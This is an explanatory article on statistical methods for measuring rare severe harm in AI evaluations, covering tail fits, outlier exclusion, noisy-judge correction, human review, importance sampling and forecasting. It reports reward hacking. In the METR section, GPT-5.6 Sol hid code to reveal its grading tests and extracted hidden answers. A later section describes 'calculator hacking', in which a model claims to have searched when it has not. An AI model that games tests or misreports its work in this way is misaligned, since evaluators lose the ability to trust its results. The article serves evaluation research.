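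Four open-weight models completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a heavy tail, 0 for an exponential tail, and negative for a tail with an upper limit.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared a small Qwen model with a version whose inputs had added noise. The pilot's threshold was the 95th percentile, so each estimate of ξ rested on only 100 scores. The estimates were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed a statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, which reduced the gap from 0.28 to 0.009.

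A gap that large would make a tail correction useless. The multiplier a/(a − 1), which equals 1/(1 − ξ), is about 3 for the first pilot estimate and 34 for the second. With the same threshold and number of severe responses, sampling noise alone would have made one version's tail appear to contribute roughly ten times as much harm as the other's.

Even the large run gave misleading estimates of ξ. They were between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies an extremely heavy tail and, above 1, an infinite mean, but no Detoxify score can exceed 1. Many toxic completions scored just below that maximum, which distorted the fit. Raising the threshold changed the estimate for one model from 1.21 to −1.01. Zhou then converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), a scale without a maximum. The fits became acceptable at the 99th percentile, and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

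Converting the scores fixes the fit but doesn't recover the lost information about severity. Detoxify's score is the probability that a text is toxic, and it barely distinguishes among clearly toxic texts. For example, three completions that scored above 0.995 were a fictional murder threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument. Averaging the converted scores also doesn't give an average of harm.

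The choice of threshold caused a third false result. At the 97th percentile, two models appeared to differ by 0.139 in ξ, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. The difference didn't persist at the other four thresholds. An evaluator who had chosen only the 97th percentile, even in good faith, would have reported a difference between the models.

Zhou also gives the number of scores above the threshold that each model needs for a test to detect a true difference Δ in ξ with 80% probability:

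2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For light tails and a difference of 0.10, this is about 1,570 scores, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. For a tail with a = 1.5, the same formula gives about 4,400 scores. Zhou's full procedure is stricter than this test and reaches 80% power only for differences of about 0.15. The overall negative result rests on the one pair of models similar enough to compare, but the failures at earlier steps don't depend on that pair.

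### How many severe episodes are enough

Reducing the weight of severe episodes suits the same conditions as capping, and it helps most when the evaluator expects about one severe episode per sample. In the running example, the conditional-bias estimator lowers the typical error by only 9%, and it understates mean harm by 20% on average. With ten severe episodes, the ordinary mean does equally well and has no bias. An evaluator who reduces the weight should also publish the ordinary mean, so that readers can see how much harm the adjustment removes from the estimate.

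Unlike reduced weight, a fitted tail can allow for harm more severe than anything in the sample. It needs roughly 35 severe scores to show that the mean is finite, about 100 for a rough estimate, and thousands to compare the tails of two models. These figures assume a = 1.5 and a tail that follows the fitted curve. The milder failures also have to come from the same process as the worst ones. If most harmful episodes are careless errors and the catastrophic ones are deliberate sabotage, a curve fitted to the errors can't be used to estimate the harm from sabotage.

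Once an evaluator has 100 severe episodes, a tail model may no longer be necessary. If harm is scored on a scale with a maximum, and those episodes have similar scores and account for most of the harm, the ordinary mean has a random error of only about 10%. But the ordinary mean can remain unstable even in very large samples when harm is measured in units without a practical maximum, such as money lost or people affected. A tail model is then worth fitting if the evaluator reports the result for several thresholds and exponents.

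## What should be done when an extreme episode may be an error?

The best argument for trimming is that some severe scores are wrong. A test environment can break, a task can contain a mistake, and a judge can misread a harmless transcript. An evaluator can't tell these errors from real harm by the scores alone, and so has to examine the episode itself. If the evidence shows a mistake, the evaluator can correct the score or run the episode again. If doubt remains, the evaluator can publish the result both with and without the episode.

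### Why a high score is poor evidence of error

Errors in AI evaluations are common, but many don't produce extreme scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading program that altered the files it was checking, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3% and changed the ranking of the best agents. The false results were ordinary passes, so trimming would not have singled them out. The researchers corrected them by replaying each agent's recorded actions and grading again.

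In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to the DeepSeek model failed. The software treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged it as a rule violation, so technical faults looked like misconduct.

The chance that a score of 100 is false depends on how often the judge gives that score by mistake and how often the model really causes such harm. If each happens once in 1,000 episodes, half of the 100s are false. If mistakes are ten times rarer than real cases, about 9% are false. The same calculation applies to a score of 1. A high score isn't necessarily more likely to be a mistake than a low one, though it distorts the results more if it is. An impossible value, such as 1,000 on a scale that stops at 100, is an exception because it must be a mistake.

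Researchers in other fields ask for separate evidence of an error before deleting an outlier. *Outlying observations and missing values* allows deletion only if researchers find an independent explanation, such as faulty equipment, though it accepts trimmed means for describing where most of the data lie. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* says researchers should still report the points they exclude and check whether any conclusion depends on the exclusion.

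Unusual results are still a good guide to what people should check first. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong used statistics to find test questions that unusually many models got wrong, and a language model helped choose which to send to human reviewers. Of the questions flagged for review, 84% had demonstrable flaws. Deleting all of them without review would also have removed the 16% that had no demonstrable flaws.

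### Exclusion rules fixed in advance

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to write down their exclusion rules before they see any results. The rules should exclude runs for specific causes, such as a simulator that stops responding, and never because the outcome was unfavourable. Researchers should also report how many runs they excluded and, if the exclusions change the headline figure, show it with and without them.

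Evaluators have too much freedom if they choose the rules for excluding episodes after seeing the results. *Big little lies* includes selective exclusion of data among the most common forms of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. It cites a review that found 39 techniques for identifying outliers, many with adjustable cutoffs. An evaluator who tried several of these on harm scores could pick whichever made the model look safest.

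*Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle several jobs at once, has a suitable rule. Its researchers repeat a run only if a documented infrastructure fault prevented a valid score. The new run uses the same task, model and settings, and replaces the old one. The researchers never exclude a run for a low score or choose the best of several valid attempts.

Excluding episodes because of faults in the test environment can still bias the harm rate if the evaluator looks for faults only in harmful episodes. Suppose 20% of all episodes contain a fault, unrelated to whether the model caused harm. If the evaluator inspects only the harmful episodes and excludes the faulty ones, a harm rate of 1% falls to about 0.8%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by inspecting every episode or by excluding episodes based on an automatic error log.

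*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) shows how to check whether a rule for excluding episodes affects the results. A language model played the user in its tests, and an audit of 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The study excluded a run only if the mistake could have changed the result on a criterion that the agent failed. That rule favours the agents, because it never removes an undeserved pass. But excluding every run in which the simulated user made a mistake changed no result by more than 2 percentage points.

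The people who decide which episodes to exclude should also not know which model produced them. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* recommends that researchers make exclusion decisions without knowing which treatment an animal received. Similarly, people running an AI evaluation could give reviewers the error logs without the model's name or the episode's severity score.

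Researchers can commit to their plans for large AI studies in advance. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI pre-registered *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of unsanctioned behaviour that used more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models.

When someone can document a mistake, correcting it is better than deleting the episode. *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?* (2026), which covers 358 collections of behavioural studies, recommends correcting erroneous values and keeping the corrected ones. For example, if a judge misread a harmless transcript, the evaluator should change the score to 0 and still count the episode.

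### When most flags are false

A judge that is right 99% of the time on harmless episodes can still produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%. The judge flags 90% of harmful episodes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). These are the expected results for 100,000 episodes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
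| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of episodes, almost eleven times the true harm rate, and only about 8% of the flags are right.

Harm rates below 1% are realistic. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of a set of real coding tasks.

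*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violence, gives the general condition. For at least half the flags to be right, sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the true rate. This minimum is 99 for a true rate of 1% and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. The judge in the example has a ratio of only 90. To reach 999 with the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of harmless episodes.

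### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a formula from 1978 recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the flagged share, r, into correct and false flags:

r = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

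For the example, this is

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

or 0.1%, the true harm rate.

Trimming the top 1% of these yes/no flags would give 0.09%, which is also close, but only because the judge happens to flag 1% of harmless episodes by mistake.

Even a small mistake in the assumed specificity ruins the correction:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
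|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01%, reported as 0 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |
| 100% | 1.21% |

Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the result only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and calculate its uncertainty. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and n for the number of episodes. People also label m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful transcripts to measure the judge's errors. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

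[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When the harm rate p is 0.001, p² is one millionth, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the standard error, while uncertainty about specificity counts nearly in full. With 100,000 episodes and 10,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the harm rate of 0.1 points. If people instead read 10,000 random transcripts and counted the harmful ones, the standard error would be 0.03 points.

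Evaluators often have far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. It measured the judge's specificity on 94 pairs of comments, and the judge classified 91 of them correctly. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which may be tolerable for a common event but is 18 times a harm rate of 0.1%.

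Other formulas use human labels more efficiently, but they can't make up for the shortage of harmful cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes one that predicts the harm rate from the judge's labels, then adds the average prediction error on a human-labelled sample. With 10,000 human labels in this example, the estimate's variance would be only about 7% lower than with the human labels alone.

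When evaluators compare two models, measuring a judge's errors once and using the same correction for both can also bias the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this bias grows as the judge gets worse. In a real test on biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

When harm is rare, the same reversal can happen even with a good judge. Suppose model A has a true harm rate of 0.2% and model B has 0.1%. The judge's specificity is 99.1% on A's transcripts and 98.9% on B's, but the evaluator assumes 99% for both. The corrected rates are 0.09% for A and 0.21% for B, so B, the safer model, appears more than twice as harmful as A.

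*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits, reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, meaning a check on how far the result depends on an assumption. Its main results are the rate of violations that software can verify, which is a lower bound, and a higher rate that adds the judge's flags. For rare harm, the correction is not reliable enough for much more than a sensitivity analysis.

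Evaluators can also use a noisy judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. In the simulations of *Noisy but Valid* (2026), an adjusted test kept the chance of certifying an unsafe model below 5%, even when the judge wrongly flagged most good answers. However, the test also failed to certify safe models more often.

### Human review of every severe flag

When harm is rare, having people check the flagged episodes is usually better than correcting the number of flags. In the example, someone would read 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000. An accurate reader would confirm 90 of them and change the other 999 scores to 0. The confirmed harm rate would be 0.09%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points.

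Even an imperfect human reader can catch most of the false flags. A reader who has the same error rates as the judge, but whose mistakes are independent of the judge's, would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 89% of the confirmed cases would then be real, compared with 8% of the original flags. The reader's confirmations are more reliable than the judge's flags because harm is far more common among flagged episodes than among all episodes.

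The evaluator should also read a random sample of unflagged episodes, because reviewing only the flagged ones never finds the ten harmful episodes that the judge missed and so can't raise the harm figure. If the evaluator samples 3,000 unflagged episodes and all are harmless, missed harm is unlikely to exceed about 0.1% of episodes. Adding the 0.09% already confirmed gives a harm rate between 0.09% and about 0.19%, before allowing for the smaller random error in the confirmed cases.

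Missed problems can outnumber false alarms. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that took food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for these misses, because a flag rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less whatever the true rate is.

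The judge model had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the quality check failed conversations only for technical breakdowns or under a few fixed rules. Human review of the judge's notes would therefore have found defects that its official verdicts missed.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, two experts who classified the actions of phone-operating agents agreed on 86.1% of a sample of 158 outputs before discussing them. An evaluation therefore needs a rule for episodes that remain in doubt.

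### METR's three treatments of cheating runs

A June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that rule can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks, which reflects capability rather than harm. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

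METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's statement before publication, but METR says that it didn't change any of its own conclusions as a result.

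Discarding the flagged runs produced an estimate six times as high as METR's standard method did. It also left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model. Such tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. After the runs were discarded, the upper end of the estimate's interval was almost 900 times the lower end, compared with eight times under the standard method.

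Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. With more long tasks, discarding a few runs is less likely to leave a gap, but evaluators still have to decide whether a cheating run counts as a success, a failure or neither.

The same problem would be worse in a harm evaluation, because breaking the rules of a test may itself be the harm. An agent that uses a stolen password to finish a task spoils the capability measurement, but it also does something its user never authorised. If the five most severe episodes in the invented set of 1,000 all involved such rule-breaking, discarding them as invalid would lower mean harm from 0.165 to 0.025.

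### One doubtful episode among 1,000

Suppose the evaluator of the 1,000 episodes doubts the single score of 100. What should happen to the score depends on what a reviewer finds in the record:

| Finding | Treatment | Mean harm | Rate of severity 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm was real | Keep the score | 0.165 | 0.5% |
| The judge exaggerated a harm of severity 10 | Change to 10 | 0.075 | 0.5% |
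| The judge misread a harmless transcript | Change to 0 | 0.065 | 0.4% |
| The environment broke before the model acted | Rerun, or exclude if impossible | 0.065 if excluded | 0.4% if excluded |
| Nobody can tell | Report both results | 0.165 with it, 0.065 without it | 0.5% with it, 0.4% without it |

Clinical researchers have a similar rule for unresolved cases, set out in TGA's *Statistical principles for clinical trials* (2024), the Australian regulator's copy of an international guideline. If a trial's plan had no procedure for outliers, researchers should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one other that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, then discuss the difference.

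Reporting both results also shows whether the possible error affects a decision. If the highest acceptable mean harm is 0.2, the model passes on both results, and if it is 0.05, the model fails on both. If the limit is 0.1, the decision depends on this one episode, so it deserves more investigation.

An evaluator who needs a single figure can weight the extreme episode's score by the probability, q, that it is real. Expected mean harm is then 0.065 + 0.1q. This exceeds a limit of 0.1 when q is above 35%, so an episode that is probably an error can still cause the model to fail. But q is a judgement, and publishing both ends of the range lets readers use their own estimate.

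Rerunning the task can help show whether the episode was an error. If the model has a 5% chance of repeating the behaviour on each run, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A repeat would show that the first case was probably real. No repeats would suggest that the behaviour is rare on this task, but wouldn't prove that the first score was wrong. The evaluator should report these extra runs separately, because adding dozens of runs of one suspicious task to the average would change the mix of tasks.

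If the four scores of 10 are also in doubt, the range widens to 0.025–0.165. This range covers only doubt about the scores, not the random error from having just 1,000 episodes.

### Runs that crash or do nothing useful

An episode can also be missing a severe score. In animal studies of stroke, a treatment can appear to reduce brain damage if the animals with the worst damage die before anyone measures it. Similarly, an AI agent could crash a test by deleting files that the test environment needs. If the evaluator discards every crashed run as a technical fault, the results will omit that harm.

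Such losses are hard to see from published scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. The losses can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analysed why agents fail at command-line tasks and filtered out roughly 27% of trials because of infrastructure errors.

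That analysis did keep runs that hit the time limit, and graded them on the state the agent had left behind. This is a good rule for measuring harm too, because an agent can do damage before its time runs out. For the same reason, an evaluator should read the record of a crashed run up to the crash.

A technical fault can be hard to distinguish from the model's own behaviour. In *MANGO Arena*, seven DeepSeek calls still failed after the developers fixed their settings, because the model used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer. The paper recommends separating an agent's decisions from cases in which it never decided, and reporting the number of those cases on its own.

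Runs without useful action can make a weak model look safe. Tang and colleagues tested phone-operating agents at 684 moments when the next tap could cause harm, such as an unauthorised payment. They counted safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything relevant:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Unsafe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% |
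| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

AutoGLM avoided harm 90.5% of the time, more often than Seed, but mostly because it did nothing relevant. When it acted, it was unsafe a third of the time. The last column isn't a perfect comparison either, since each model acted in a different set of situations. Reporting all three outcomes avoids choosing one denominator.

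Few evaluations separate outcomes this way. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 agent-safety evaluations. Only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome, and 79 grouped running out of budget with failure.

Bouke treats a run that reaches its limit as unfinished, because the agent might have caused harm later. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of an action the agent isn't permitted to take, and either one ends the run. By Bouke's formula, about 9% of runs end in such an action if the limit is 10 attempts, and about 43% if it is 100. Because the harm rate depends on the limit, the two should be reported together.

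*AGIBenchmark* (2026) proposes calculating the result twice when some runs can't be scored, once counting them all as failures and once counting them all as successes. When harm is rare, even a few missing runs make the range between the two results wide. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs (99.5%) in its additional tests. In a harm evaluation of that size with two harmful runs among those scored, the harm rate would be 0.1% if the 11 missing runs were all harmless and 0.6% if they were all harmful.

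## How can rare severe harm be measured and reported without trimming?

An ordinary evaluation is often too small to find rare severe harm, even when every score is correct and no run is missing. If a model causes severe harm in 0.05% of episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes contains no case about 61% of the time, so even an untrimmed report usually understates the rate. Evaluators can state how much harm the sample may have missed and use methods that find more severe cases in the same number of runs.

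### What zero, one or five cases can show

At a true rate of 0.05%, another 30% of samples contain exactly one severe episode and give a rate of 0.1%, double the true one. A rate based on so few cases needs an interval, such as the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. If the true rate were at the lower end of this interval, 2.5% of samples would contain at least as many severe episodes as the evaluator saw. If it were at the upper end, 2.5% would contain that many or fewer.

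| Severe episodes in 1,000 | Observed rate | 95% exact interval | Equivalent in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 0 to 3,700 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 25 to 5,600 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% | 1,600 to 11,600 |

For a count of zero, there is a shortcut. The chance of seeing no case in n episodes at a true rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This equals 5% when np is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

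95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

This "rule of three" gives 0.3% for 1,000 episodes without a case. The table has 0.37% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes with no case to show that severe harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. If one case turns up, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

These intervals assume that the episodes are independent. Suppose the 1,000 episodes are ten runs of each of 100 tasks, and each task either always causes severe harm or never does. The evaluation then has only 100 independent observations, so a count of zero gives an upper limit of 3% instead of 0.3%. Most evaluations probably fall between these extremes. Generalised linear mixed models can account for differences between tasks. NIST applied this method to the results of 22 language models on three question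 benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Testing risky requests more often

The most efficient way to find more severe cases is to run more episodes where harm is likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose 1% of users' requests are high-risk, 5% of those lead to severe harm, and no other requests do. The overall rate of severe harm is then 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain, on average, ten high-risk requests and 0.5 severe cases.

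If the evaluator instead runs 1,000 high-risk requests, about 50 will cause severe harm. Multiplying that 5% rate by the 1% of requests that are high-risk gives an overall rate of 0.05%, with a standard error of about 0.007 percentage points. Matching that precision with random requests would take more than 100,000 episodes.

The calculation depends on knowing how common high-risk requests are. If the evaluator assumes they make up 1% of requests and their true share is 2%, the estimate is half what it should be. The evaluator also has to run some ordinary requests, because harm in that group would otherwise count as zero.

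### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. The evaluator takes answers from a modified version of the model that causes harm more often, then reduces the weight of each answer to correct for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method to estimate how likely a language model is to answer a given query harmfully:

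estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers. The tested model gives answer xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the modified model gives it with probability q(xᵢ). The value h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 if not. If the modified model gives some harmful answer 100 times as often as the tested model, each appearance counts as one hundredth of a case. The estimate is unbiased as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer the tested model can.

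The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest harm. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, but if the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, a set of that size contains no harmful answer 37% of the time. They excluded queries with no harmful answer from the comparison and acknowledge that the reference figures are less reliable at very low probabilities.

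They also used plain sampling to show how much a single answer can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries, without any tricks to get round the safety training. For the single answer, each model chose the most likely next word at every step.

| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
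| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so it isn't a harm rate and is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of completely safe queries. Angell and colleagues warn that judge models make mistakes, so someone should read a sample of the rare flagged answers before accepting the 74.0% figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

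The estimated probability of a harmful answer may also change greatly when a query is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and some changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Sampling many answers to each query therefore can't replace testing a wide range of queries.

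Importance sampling can reintroduce extreme values through the weights. Suppose the tested model gives an openly harmful answer once in 20,000 tries and a subtly harmful one equally often, so its true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000. The modified model gives openly harmful answers half the time, but subtly harmful ones only once in 1,000 tries. Each openly harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001, and each subtly harmful one has a weight of 0.05.

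With 500 samples, 61% of evaluations would contain no subtle case and give an estimate of about half the true rate. Those with one would give an estimate of about one and a half times the true rate. Capping the weights at 0.001 would make the results more stable, but it would remove 98% of the subtle answers' contribution and lower the average estimate to 51% of the true rate. Capping severity scores causes the same bias. It would be better to use a modified model whose harmful answers are more like those of the tested model.

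Outside evaluators can't easily use this method on a closed commercial model, because Angell and colleagues' version requires access to the model's internal parameters. They tested it only on single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage and left longer conversations to future work.

### Reaching severe cases step by step

Rare-event simulation can work through an ordinary public interface. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a version called RARETRAP:

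1. Send the model 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a defined distribution, and score the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. The score at that cut-off becomes the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts. Accept a changed prompt only if its response still reaches the threshold, and otherwise keep the previous one. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
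4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until the target severity is within reach.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each threshold.

If F₁ to Fₘ are increasingly severe events, and Fₘ is the target, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Like trimming, the procedure sorts scores and discards some of them, but it discards the mild ones and keeps track of how many there were.

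The paper measures excessive length and repetition, which waste computing resources, rather than harmful content. One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt:

| Threshold | Share of the current prompts that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 0.01 |
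| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.001 |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

This estimate took 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response of that length, with a 29% chance of producing none. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 responses. Random prompts would have been good enough there, since 1,900 of them would have produced about 25 such responses.

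Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A random process chooses the tokens in their prompts, so the prompts may not resemble anything a user would type. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the small model that helps generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The results agreed with plain sampling in the four cases the researchers compared, but the researchers didn't validate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

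To apply the method to harm, an evaluator would need a more gradual score than the one in the invented set of 1,000 episodes. Because 97% of those episodes score 0, the cut-off for the top 10% is also 0, and the first step would not bring the search any closer to severe harm. The evaluator could instead score each prompt by the estimated probability of a harmful response. The search may still miss a catastrophe that has no milder version, such as a model occasionally deleting a database without causing any smaller problem first.

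### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

Users may send a model millions of times as many queries as its evaluators did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict how a model will behave at that larger scale from the riskiest queries in a small test. It measures each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer shows it.

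They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and write Q(n) for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for rare enough queries, these scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score. If the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing harm and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, the line predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000.

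A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If query i has a harm probability of pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, that is 63%.

The main tests used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

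The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too high are the safer error, but a single forecast still isn't dependable. The line is fitted to ten queries, so a different test set can move it considerably, much as a few scores moved the fitted tails for toxicity. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and didn't study the effect of users changing their behaviour or attackers adapting.

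In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share showing each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so the developer can see how accurate the forecast was.

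The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused problems before, only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

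That correlation may partly reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11.

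The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

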